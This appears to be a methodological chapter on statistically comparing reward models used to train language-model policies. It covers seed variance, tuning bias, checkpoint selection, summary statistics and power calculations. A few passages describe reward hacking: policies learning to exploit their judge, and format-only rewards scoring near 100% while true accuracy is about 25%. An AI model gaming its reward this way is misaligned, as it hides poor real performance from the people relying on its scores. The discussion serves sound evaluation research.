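Whether recipe claims need many judges depends on σ(judge), which is not well known. The most thorough evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which used models that are small by current standards. The researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 judges per task and size.

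These judges performed almost identically on held-out preference data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had a mean accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of judges choose the best of 16 summaries, those with different pretraining seeds agreed only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for those that shared a pretrained copy. Random choices would agree about 6% of the time. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, as the policies moved away from the kind of text the judges had trained on.

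The resulting policies also differed. On a dialogue task, policies trained with three of the five judges wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data were lists. The effect was weaker with the other two judges. Eisenstein and colleagues plot a single training curve per judge, so some of this difference may be run-to-run variation. With all five judges, summaries on the Reddit task grew much longer than the preferred examples. The recipe causes this fault, so a researcher comparing recipes would detect it with any of the judges. The list habit, however, could make a recipe look better or worse depending on which judge the researcher happened to train.

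Each group of five judges of one size shares a pretrained copy, so the 25 judges are not independent draws from a recipe that includes pretraining. The judge term in the formula therefore splits into σ²(pretraining)/5 + σ²(fine-tuning)/25. The difference between 40% and 57% agreement suggests that the pretraining variance matters a good deal. Most researchers cannot repeat pretraining, so they start from a published model. Their claims about a recipe hold only for that model, and they need to vary only the fine-tuning seeds.

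Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found disagreement even among judges that shared nearly all their weights. Their ten "identically configured" reward models were small output layers on one frozen 2-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. The score difference between preferred and rejected answers also varied from judge to judge, so the judges did not merely add different constants to their scores.

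This is weaker evidence about policies than about scores. One judge may use a wider scale than another, which would make the differences between their scores vary even if both ranked the answers in the same order. GRPO would largely remove this difference in scale. Banerjee and colleagues also rewarded every policy in their ensemble experiment with the average of the same ten output layers, instead of training a separate policy with each layer. They trained eighty policies with each of two versions of PPO, which is far more than usual, but because the policies shared the same ten layers, n was 80 and k was 1 in the formula.

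### A better judge for one starting model may be worse for another

The PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues show that a judge's value can depend strongly on the policy. They trained one starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models and averaged each final policy's scores on nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1. For each judge, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint across various settings. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, measures how often a reward model prefers the correct answer.

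| Judges | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu models, training prompts similar to the policy's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped preference labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on a different set of prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

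The judges built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them scored about 4.5 points lower than those trained with the nine good Tulu-based judges. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage has a narrow meaning here, since Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training.

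The gap between the two groups is convincing for this starting model, because each group includes several judges and the best Llama-based result is 3.1 points below the worst of the nine. The order within the nine is less certain. Two of them have the same listed base model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a difference of 0.8 points, or two thirds of the group's range. Two of the Llama-based judges also share a listed recipe, and their policies differ by 1.3 points.

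The advice about lineage implies an interaction, meaning that the difference between two judges changes with the starting model. Malik and colleagues did not test this directly, since none of their runs started from a Llama Instruct policy. Suppose a Tulu-based judge brings a Tulu policy to 60 and a Llama-based judge brings it to 56. If the Tulu-based judge would bring a Llama policy to 62 and the Llama-based judge would bring it to 66, lineage matters because the better judge depends on the policy. If those two scores were reversed, the Llama-based judge would be worse for both policies. The published runs are consistent with either case. A thousand more seeds on the Tulu policy would measure the 4-point difference very precisely but would not show which case is true.

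Some indirect evidence suggests that the Llama-based judges are not simply poor. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the same Tulu model, without any training, the Llama-based ones did better than all the others used in PPO. They could pick out the starting policy's good answers but still failed to train it well. Razin and colleagues also construct two judges and two families of simplified starting policies, all with the same true reward at the start, such that each judge is better for training one of the families. The construction works because each family almost never gives one particular answer, and a judge that needs this answer to separate good from bad gives nearly equal scores to everything else. This proves that the better judge can depend on the starting policy, but does not show how common this is among real models.

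A crossed design, in which every judge trains every starting model, can detect an interaction between judge and starting model. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) tabulates its results this way, giving scores on 20 benchmarks by policy model and reward model. Each combination needs repeat runs, because otherwise one lucky run looks the same as an interaction.

For a claim about starting models in general, the variance of the difference between two judges includes another term, σ²(interaction)/s, where s is the number of starting models and σ(interaction) is the spread of judge A's advantage across them. If that spread is 3 points, the standard error cannot fall below 3 points with one starting model or 1.5 points with four, however many seeds are run. With only one starting model, the researcher cannot estimate the spread. Four closely related models may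 understate it, so the choice of models limits the claim as much as their number does.

### Tuning the settings for each judge

Training settings can bias a comparison in ways that repetition cannot correct. In PPO, the policy maximises the judge's score minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If judge B's scores are spread twice as widely as judge A's, the same λ restrains B's policy half as much. GRPO's rescaling removes this problem, but the best learning rate or number of steps can still differ between judges.

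Eisenstein and colleagues published results for several values of λ, so readers can see how much the choice of λ matters. The table shows the advantage, on the Reddit task, of a judge that averages five reward models with different pretraining seeds over a single reward model. The advantage is in the units of the larger reward model that served as the evaluator.

| λ | Judges with 220 million parameters | Judges with 3 billion parameters |
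|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Best λ for each judge | 0.05 | 0.64 |

For the small judges, the average of five did best at λ = 0.03 and the single model at 0.1. Tuning λ for the average and reusing it for the single model would give the average an advantage of 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 it has when each uses its own best setting. Tuning for the single model would give 0.03. At λ = 0.01 the advantage looks very large, mostly because the single small model does very badly with such a weak penalty. A penalty that is too strong can hide a difference. At λ = 0.3 the large judges appear equal because neither policy can move far enough from the starting model to benefit from a better judge.

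A team that will replace its current judge without retuning anything should compare the two judges at its existing settings. The result applies to that replacement, but the new judge may lose only because the settings suit the old one. To find out which judge can train the better policy, the team should tune both with the same number of trial runs, the same kind of search and the same rule for choosing the winner. The search also has to cover a wide enough range of settings. In Eisenstein and colleagues' results, both kinds of large judge did best with a penalty of 0.01, the lowest value tried, so an even weaker penalty might have changed the difference between them.

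Each judge must get the same number of trials because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the excess grows with the number of trials. If ten settings are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 4.6 points on average. With five settings the excess is about 3.5 points, and with one it is zero. A judge with ten trials would therefore seem about 1.1 points better than an equally good judge with five. Choosing the best checkpoint within a run has a similar but smaller effect, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Once the settings are chosen, the team should discard the trial scores and train new policies with new seeds for the comparison.

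Tuning takes a lot of compute. Five trials and three new runs per judge make 16 runs for two judges, and the same compute would allow eight comparison runs per judge at fixed settings. With a σ(run) of 3 points and negligible evaluation noise, the standard error of each arm's mean would be 1.1 points at fixed settings and 1.7 after tuning. A compromise that needs less compute is to check whether a surprising result holds when the settings change. Malik and colleagues did this by retraining with the judges that had done unexpectedly badly, using a weaker penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05). The extra attempts gave these judges more chances to produce a high score, but the gap remained.

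## How to score a run and summarise an arm

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at intervals. To compare judges, a researcher reduces each run to one score and then summarises each arm's scores in one or two numbers. The method used for either step can change which judge looks better, so the researcher should choose both methods before looking at the results.

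### Which point of a run to score

A researcher can score a run by its final checkpoint, its checkpoint at a fixed earlier step, or its best checkpoint. They can also use the area under the learning curve, which equals the average score during training when divided by the number of steps. Or they can score each policy when it has moved a fixed distance from the starting model.

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting model, the divergence on a prompt x is

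KL(π‖π₀) = E[ ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x) ]

where the average runs over answers y that the trained policy gives. It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability. If the starting model chooses between two answers with even odds and the trained policy gives the first one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

Here are invented curves for one run with each judge:

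| Step | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, score | 50 | 60 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| Judge A, KL | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Judge B, score | 50 | 53 | 57 | 61 | 64 |
| Judge B, KL | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Judge B wins by 4 points both at the final checkpoint and at a KL divergence of 10. Judge A wins by 8 points at step 1,000, by 1 point when each run is scored at its best checkpoint, and by 3.5 points on the area under the curve.

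All of these results are valid, but they measure different things. A team with enough compute for 1,000 steps should compare the judges at 1,000 steps. A team that wants to change its model as little as possible has a reason to compare at equal KL, though KL divergence increases with harmless changes in formatting as well as harmful changes in content. The area under the curve mainly measures how fast a policy learns, rather than the quality of the checkpoint a team would deploy.

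The choice of checkpoint can also reverse the ranking of real runs. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school mathematics for 200 GRPO steps with two seeds. The first seed peaked at 55.3% at step 150 and finished at 52.0%. The second peaked at 53.6% at the last evaluation. The first seed leads by 1.7 points on best checkpoints and trails by 1.6 points on final ones. Each gap is about 20 questions, and both runs had the same reward. If each run had used a different judge, the choice between best and final checkpoints would have determined which judge appeared better.

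The disagreement was larger when Hou varied the learning rate, with one seed per setting. The run with the highest rate reached 47.8% at step 30 and then fell to 37.2% by step 80, when the run with the lowest rate was at 45.4% and still climbing. The highest-rate run is 2.4 points ahead if we compare best checkpoints, but 8.2 points behind if we compare final ones.

Scoring only the last checkpoint makes the result depend on how the policy happened to perform at that moment. Averaging several late checkpoints is a simple remedy. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, scores each run by its mean over the last 10% of training.

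### Why the best checkpoint scores too high

Reporting the best of several checkpoints overstates a run's score for the same reason that reporting the best of several tuning trials does. If a policy has stopped improving and its checkpoint scores vary independently around a plateau, the highest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the plateau.

A run's best checkpoint scores above its plateau by an amount proportional to the size of the fluctuations, so taking the best checkpoint favours the noisier arm. Suppose both judges' policies plateau at 60, but the scores fluctuate with a standard deviation of 1 point for judge A and 3 points for judge B. With ten independent checkpoints per run, the best scores average 61.5 for judge A and 64.6 for judge B. Judge B falsely appears 3.1 points better, and adding runs only makes that lead look more certain. Correlation between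 checkpoints reduces the bias. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the lead falls to about 2.2 points.

The problem is worse when the two arms are scored by different rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined published comparisons of game-playing algorithms, including a claim that CURL beat an older algorithm, DER. CURL's published score was the maximum of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, its result was far above CURL's.

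*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows roughly how large this effect is in language models. It scored 24 arms by three rules: the checkpoint with the best average, the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and the checkpoint at a common training budget. Compared with the common budget, choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark added 1.98 points to the baseline arms and 1.71 to the arms with the new method. Because the bias was nearly the same for both groups, the main leads remained, but several arms less than a point apart changed rank.

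Part of the excess can be real. A checkpoint may score highest because the policy was truly better at that step or because noise raised its score. If the policy's true quality and the evaluation noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points across ten checkpoints, the best score will exceed the plateau by about 4.4 points on average, but the policy behind it will be only about 2.2 points better. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another removes the half due to noise. The remaining 2.2 points are a fair result for a team that will also select its checkpoint this way.

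*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, follows this approach. It saves a checkpoint after every optimiser step and picks the best one on a separate set of newly generated questions, so the test benchmarks don't affect the choice. But it scores those questions with the judge that supplied the training reward, which would be risky in a comparison of judges. A policy that has learned to exploit its judge keeps scoring well with that judge while its real quality falls. Hou rewarded two runs only for the format of their answers. Both scored nearly 100% throughout when validated with the same reward, but their true accuracy was 26.0% and 22.5%. Selection should therefore use the independent evaluator, on prompts that are not in the final test.

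The same bias arises when a researcher trains several policies with one judge and reports the best. Agarwal and colleagues argue that reporting the best of five runs tests the procedure "train five and keep the best", so the five runs count as a single trial. This applies even if the researcher justifies the choice on the grounds that a company would also deploy its best run. A comparison of two judges would need several groups of five runs for each judge.

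### Judges that train at different speeds

The choice of step matters more for judges than for many other comparisons because judges can differ greatly in how fast they train a policy. Razin and colleagues trace much of this difference to reward variance. For one prompt, it is

Var(r) = E[ (r(x,y) − r̄(x))² ]

where r(x,y) is the judge's score for answer y and r̄(x) is its average score over the answers that the policy gives to that prompt. A judge that gives half of the policy's answers 0.4 and the other half 0.6 has a reward variance of 0.01. If it gave them 0 and 1, the variance would be 0.25.

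Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training, and t the time until the policy's expected reward on some prompt has risen by γ. The reward can be the judge's own score or the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove that

t ≥ C / V^(1/3), with C = min{ 1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3λ)) } / (8L²J²)

Here λ is the weight of the KL penalty, L is the maximum length of an answer, and J is a bound on how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. If C is the same for both judges, cutting V from 0.25 to 0.01 makes the minimum time 2.9 times as long. The formula sets only a lower limit, so a model can still train slowly with a high-variance judge. Doubling all of a judge's scores quadruples V, which is why Razin and colleagues put all judges on a common scale before comparing them.

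In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with seven rewards, using three runs for each. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Five of the rewards ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. They made the sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The seventh was the true reward, with a variance of 0.26.

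The sixth judge raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate judges. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect judge raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect judges levelled off and could reverse as the policies learned to exploit the judges' errors. A researcher who stopped early could therefore rank these judges differently from one who trained for all six epochs.

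Scoring at equal KL would change the results again, because policies trained with accurate judges had usually moved less far from the starting model at a given level of true reward. A fixed KL therefore tends to favour accurate judges, whereas a fixed number of steps tends to favour judges with high reward variance.

It is less clear how well reward variance predicts the true gain. Across the six imperfect or flattened judges, its correlation with the gain in true reward after one epoch was 0.83. In four similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41. These experiments also used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt but does not divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does, which enlarges small differences between scores and so should weaken the effect of reward variance.

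High reward variance cannot make up for poor accuracy. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several starting models, again with three runs per combination. The table shows the mean gain in true reward after two epochs for three of the starting models. The standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.003 to 0.017.

| Judge | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
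|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with all three models, and its policies gained the most by its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers, and its policies gained the least true reward with two of the three models. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best judge for one Llama model and the worst for the other, which is direct evidence that the better judge can depend on the starting model. All of these results come from a single training length, so the order might be different with more steps.

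If the training budget is not fixed in advance, the researcher should publish the whole learning curve for each run. If the curves for two judges cross, the better judge depends on the length of training, and a reader could not see this from a score at any one step.

### Summarising ten runs

Once each run has a score, the researcher has to describe the arm. Suppose that ten runs with each judge gave these invented scores, in ascending order:

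- Judge A: 41, 45, 67, 68, 70, 71, 71, 73, 74, 75
- Judge B: 63, 64, 65, 66, 67, 67, 68, 69, 70, 71

| Summary | Judge A | Judge B | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 65.5 | 67.0 | B |
| Median | 70.5 | 67.0 | A |
| Interquartile mean | 70.0 | 67.0 | A |
| Probability of improvement | 69% | 31% | A |
| Share of runs below 50 | 20% | 0% | B |
| Average shortfall from 70 | 5.9 | 3.1 | B |

With ten scores sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. A quarter of ten is 2.5, so the third and eighth scores count half. For judge A, the interquartile mean is (67/2 + 68 + 70 + 71 + 71 + 73/2) / 5 = 70.

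The probability of improvement is the chance that a randomly chosen run with one judge beats a randomly chosen run with the other. Ten runs per arm form 100 pairs. Judge A's run wins 66 of them and ties 6, which gives 69% when each tie counts as half a win. This measure ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 1 point counts as much as a lead of 30.

The share of runs scoring below 50 depends on the choice of 50 as the threshold, so the researcher should choose the threshold in advance. The starting model's own score is a natural choice, because a run that ends below it has made the policy worse. The average shortfall, which Agarwal and colleagues call the optimality gap, measures how far runs fall below a target and gives no credit for exceeding it.

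Judge A usually trains the better policy but fails badly in two runs of ten. The choice of judge therefore depends on whether the team can train again after a failure. If the team must use the first policy it trains, the mean and the failure share matter, and judge B is the safer choice. If the team can recognise a failed policy and train again, it needs on average 1.25 runs with judge A to get a policy that scores about 71.

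Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, the probability of improvement and the optimality gap, along with a plot of the share of runs that score above each possible value. In the example, all of judge B's runs score above 60, compared with 80% of judge A's, but only 20% of B's runs score above 69, compared with 60% of A's. The two curves on the plot would therefore cross, which means that neither judge is better at every level.

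Their advice comes from a setting with many tasks. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and pooled the scores. A few games can produce scores large enough to dominate the mean, and on one of them some algorithms exceeded 50 times the human level. The interquartile mean discards these extremes but still uses half of the data. It also varied much less from sample to sample than the median over games, which was the usual summary at the time.

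These advantages mostly disappear with one task and few runs. Each score that the interquartile mean discards is now a whole run, and a very low one may be a failure that readers need to know about. With three runs, a quarter is 0.75 of a run, so software that rounds down discards nothing and reports the mean, while software that rounds up discards the highest and lowest runs and reports the median. If the scores are normally distributed, matching the mean's precision in large samples takes about 20% more runs with the interquartile mean and about 57% more with the median. The probability of improvement becomes coarse, because three runs per arm form only nine pairs and each pair shifts the result by 11 percentage points.

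Agarwal and colleagues found that 5 to 10 runs per task are enough for reliable bootstrap intervals on pooled scores, compared with 20 to 30 for a single game. This finding does not carry over to language models tested on many benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so five runs on 26 games gave 130 independently trained networks, whereas five language-model policies tested on 26 benchmarks are still only five policies.

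For a typical comparison of judges, with one evaluator and three to ten runs per arm, the mean is the best main summary. The difference between two arms' means estimates the difference in their expected scores, and it depends on every run. The researcher should also publish each run's score, which takes little space and lets readers calculate any other summary.

### When some runs collapse

Suppose 80% of the runs with judge A reach 70 and the other 20% collapse to 40, while every run with judge B reaches 66. Judge A's true mean is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64, so judge B is better by 2 points. The standard deviation of judge A's runs is 30 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 12 points.

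A researcher who trains three policies with judge A gets one of four results:

| Collapsed runs | Probability | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.4% | 60 | 70 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 9.6% | 50 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In just over half of such experiments, judge A appears to be 4 points better and perfectly consistent. No experiment with three runs gives the true mean of 64 or the true standard deviation of 12. The chance that none of n runs collapses is 0.8ⁿ, so the researcher needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. If only 5% of runs collapse, 59 runs are needed.

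Some summaries hide the collapse no matter how many runs there are. Judge A's true median is 70 because more than half of the runs succeed. The interquartile mean is also 70, because it discards the lowest quarter of runs, which includes all the failures. If 30% of runs collapsed, the interquartile mean would drop to 67, while the median would stay at 70. The probability of improvement over judge B is 80% whether the failed runs score 40 or 0. The best run's score gives no information about the failures. The mean does fall, but readers may take "64 ± 12" to mean that a typical run scores about 64, when none does. To see the collapse, readers need either the share of failed runs or the list of scores.

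Researchers don't know how often language-model training produces two such groups, because most studies have too few runs to tell. Agarwal and colleagues could see the pattern in Atari, where 100 runs of one algorithm formed separate clusters on some games. The closest case in Hou's experiments is a pair of runs trained with prompts that had no worked examples. After 80 steps, one had reached 8.9% and was still rising, while the other was at 1.3%. The starting model solved only 0.23% of the problems, so a step with 256 answers contained about 0.6 correct ones on average, and early success depended heavily on luck. A judge that rarely rewards anything the starting model does could split runs into two groups in the same way.

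A full disk or a broken connection, rather than the judge, can cause a low final score. The researcher may replace such a run if the logs show the fault and the same rule applies to both arms. But removing runs because their scores are low would raise judge A's mean from 64 to 70 and reverse the result.

### Averaging over benchmarks

When the evaluator consists of several benchmarks, most researchers combine them into one average. If the benchmarks use different units, they first need a common scale. The usual formula is

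scaled score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For Atari, the low reference is a player that acts at random and the high reference is an average human. In a comparison of judges, a researcher might use the starting model as the low reference and an established policy as the high one, but this works poorly when their scores are close.

Suppose the starting model scores 40 on two benchmarks, and the established policy scores 42 on the first and 60 on the second. Judge A's policy gains 2 points on the first benchmark and nothing on the second, so its scaled scores are 1 and 0. Judge B's policy gains nothing on the first and 10 points on the second, so its scaled scores are 0 and 0.5. Judge A has the higher scaled average, 0.5 to 0.25, although judge B's policy gained five times as many points. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with Procgen, a set of 16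 games, where a few games dominated the mean when researchers scaled scores by the results of PPO. They recommend scaling by the estimated minimum and maximum scores of each game instead. For benchmarks that measure accuracy, the chance level and 100% can serve as the minimum and maximum.

A simple average of a benchmark with 30 problems and one with 500 gives each problem in the small benchmark almost 17 times as much weight. The average is also noisier than the large benchmark alone. If the policies solve half of the problems and the evaluator grades one answer to each, sampling the problems contributes a standard error of 9.1 points on the small benchmark, 2.2 on the large one and 4.7 on the simple average. Weighting every problem equally reduces the average's standard error to 2.2, but then the result barely reflects the skill that the small benchmark tests. The weights determine what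 "better" means in the claim, so precision can't settle the choice between them. If three mathematics benchmarks and one writing benchmark have equal weights, for instance, mathematics makes up three quarters of the comparison.

The researcher should calculate the average for each policy first and only then compare runs. These invented scores show why:

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
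| Run 1 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Run 2 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Run 3 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the scores on benchmark Y were in the opposite order, each benchmark would still have a standard deviation of 5 points, but so would the average. The mean and standard deviation for each benchmark are therefore not enough to work out how much the average varies between runs.

Taking the best score on each benchmark separately can also produce an average that no single policy achieved. The best result is 70 on both benchmarks, for an average of 70, but no run averages more than 65. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* took the best checkpoint for each benchmark, so one row of its results combines three different models. This raised the average by 0.52 points over the best single checkpoint.

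Pooling all scores before taking an interquartile mean causes a related error. If one of four benchmarks is much harder than the others, its scores form the lowest quarter and are discarded. A judge could then ruin the policy's performance on that benchmark without changing the summary.

Even a properly calculated average can hide an important loss on one task when gains on others outweigh it. Li and Shi found that training their voice assistant to be brief on every task weakened its ability to chain several tool calls, the one skill that requires longer work. A comparison of judges should therefore report every policy's score on every benchmark as well as the average.

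## How many runs each judge needs

The number of runs each judge needs depends mainly on how much runs with the same judge vary and on the smallest difference between judges the researcher wants to detect. A simple formula estimates the number from these two quantities. It works well for comparisons with many runs but underestimates the number needed when there are few.

### The basic formula

Suppose each arm has n independent runs and both arms have the same standard deviation σ. The standard error of the difference between their means is then σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

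If the true difference Δ lay exactly at that threshold, the observed difference would exceed it in only half of all experiments. For 80% power, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of landing above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. This gives

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

and therefore

n = 2σ² × (z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

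where z_α = 1.96 sets the false positive rate and z_β = 0.84 sets the power. For 90% power, z_β is 1.28 and the comparison needs about a third more runs. The table shows the runs per arm for 80% power, rounded up.

| True difference | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 points | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| 2 points | 4 | 16 | 99 |
| 1 point | 16 | 63 | 393 |

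Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, and so does doubling the standard deviation σ. If a researcher's estimate of σ is off by a factor of two, the calculated number of runs will be off by a factor of four.

The figures of 16, 44 and 99 runs also appear in Verma's (2026) book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma describes the 5 points as the spread between independent training runs and warns against using any other kind of spread in the formula. But the chapter doesn't list the runs behind the 5-point figure, and a related example in it probably uses the wrong kind of spread.

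In that example, a compressed number format called NF4 makes the scores less variable, which reduces the required runs from 56 to about 7. The same reduction follows from two standard deviations in the book's appendix, 8.5 and 2.9 points, each from four seeds on 30 competition problems. The same table gives standard deviations of 3.2 and 4.1 points for models that had no reinforcement learning. Those can only come from repeated evaluations, so the table's "seeds" are probably evaluation seeds. If so, the 56 and the 7 are numbers of evaluations, not training runs. The 5 points are best treated as an example value, though some of the measured spreads between runs are just as large.

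The difference in the formula should be the smallest one that would change a decision. If a team would switch to a more expensive judge only for a gain of at least 3 points, it should plan for 3 points. It is risky to plan for a larger gain because an earlier paper reported one, since the gains reported in small studies tend to be too large.

### What a small comparison can detect

The formula assumes that the researcher knows σ. In practice they estimate it from the same runs and calculate

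t = (difference between the means) / (s√(2/n))

where s is the standard deviation estimated from both arms. This has two consequences. The threshold for significance rises, to 2.78 instead of 1.96 with three runs per arm. The estimate s also varies by chance, so a real difference can miss the threshold because the runs happened to spread widely.

If the true difference is Δ, the value of t follows a noncentral t distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, 2n − 2, and on the noncentrality parameter, Δ/(σ√(2/n)), which is the true difference in standard errors. Power is the probability that t lands beyond the threshold. Finding the Δ that makes this probability 80% gives the minimum detectable difference:

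| Runs per arm | Basic formula | Noncentral t | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.29σ | 3.07σ | 3.1 | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 1.77σ | 2.02σ | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 1.25σ | 1.32σ | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 0.89σ | 0.91σ | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The last three columns use the noncentral t distribution. The basic formula understates the minimum detectable difference by about a quarter with three runs per arm, but the two methods give almost the same value with 20.

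The correction adds one or two runs to every entry in the first table. For σ = 5, the entries become 17, 45 and 100. The extra runs matter most when the entry is small. For a difference of 2 points and σ = 1, the basic formula gives four runs per arm, but their power is only about 66%. Six runs per arm are enough for 80%.

Three runs per arm can therefore be a reasonable design if the standard deviation across runs (σ) is 1 point and only a gain of 3 points or more would matter. If σ is 5 points, the same design can reliably detect only differences that few judges are likely to produce. It would miss a real 5-point difference about five times out of six, although a table caption in Verma's book calls a 5-point gain with three seeds defensible.

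### Simulations built on control tasks

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) checked the power of several tests by simulation. They drew scores for two imaginary algorithms from known distributions, tested the difference at the 5% level, and repeated this 10,000 times for each number of runs. The table shows how often the ordinary t-test detected the difference when the scores were normally distributed.

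| Runs per arm | Difference of 0.5σ | Difference of 1σ | Difference of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 18% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 87% | – |

Their summary advice is about 100 runs for a difference of 0.5σ, 20 for 1σ and 5 to 10 for 2σ. The figure of 100 is higher than necessary because their simulations tested nothing between 50 runs (69% power) and 100 (94%). A calculation with the noncentral t distribution gives 64 runs.

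They also trained two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each to make a simulated two-legged robot run. The mean scores differed by 0.93σ, and 10 to 15 runs per algorithm were enough to detect that difference with 80% power. If the scores were normally distributed, it would take about 20. The smaller number may come from the shape of these two distributions, so it is not a safe guide for judges.

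The same calculation of how many runs are needed works for control tasks and language models because it measures differences in units of standard deviation. However, the standard deviation itself and the shape of the distribution can't be taken from control tasks. If some language model runs collapse, for instance, a calculation that assumes a normal distribution will give the wrong number of runs.

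### Why small studies exaggerate

Low power makes a researcher miss real differences. It also makes the significant results misleading.

Suppose that judge A is truly better by 2 points, σ is 5 points and each arm has three runs. The standard error of the difference is then 4.1 points, so even if the researcher knows σ exactly, an observed difference must exceed 8 points to be significant. Any significant result therefore overstates the size of the true difference at least fourfold.

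| Runs per arm | Smallest significant difference | Power | Average size of a significant difference | Significant results that favour the worse judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 8% | 9.8 | 9% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 15% | 5.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 24% | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 81% | 2.2 | almost none |

With three runs per judge, the average significant difference is almost five times the true difference, and one in eleven significant differences is in the wrong direction. When the researcher has to estimate σ, a difference usually has to be even larger to be significant. If the estimate is exactly 5, the difference has to exceed 11.3 points.

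The same happens across a field if researchers publish mainly significant comparisons. Suppose many teams compare judges whose policies truly differ by 2 points, using three runs each. The published differences will average around 10 points, and readers will conclude that the choice of judge matters far more than it does. A careful team that plans a replication to detect a 9.8-point difference will calculate that six runs per arm are enough. That replication has about 10% power to detect the real 2-point difference, so it will probably fail even though the original finding was in the right direction.

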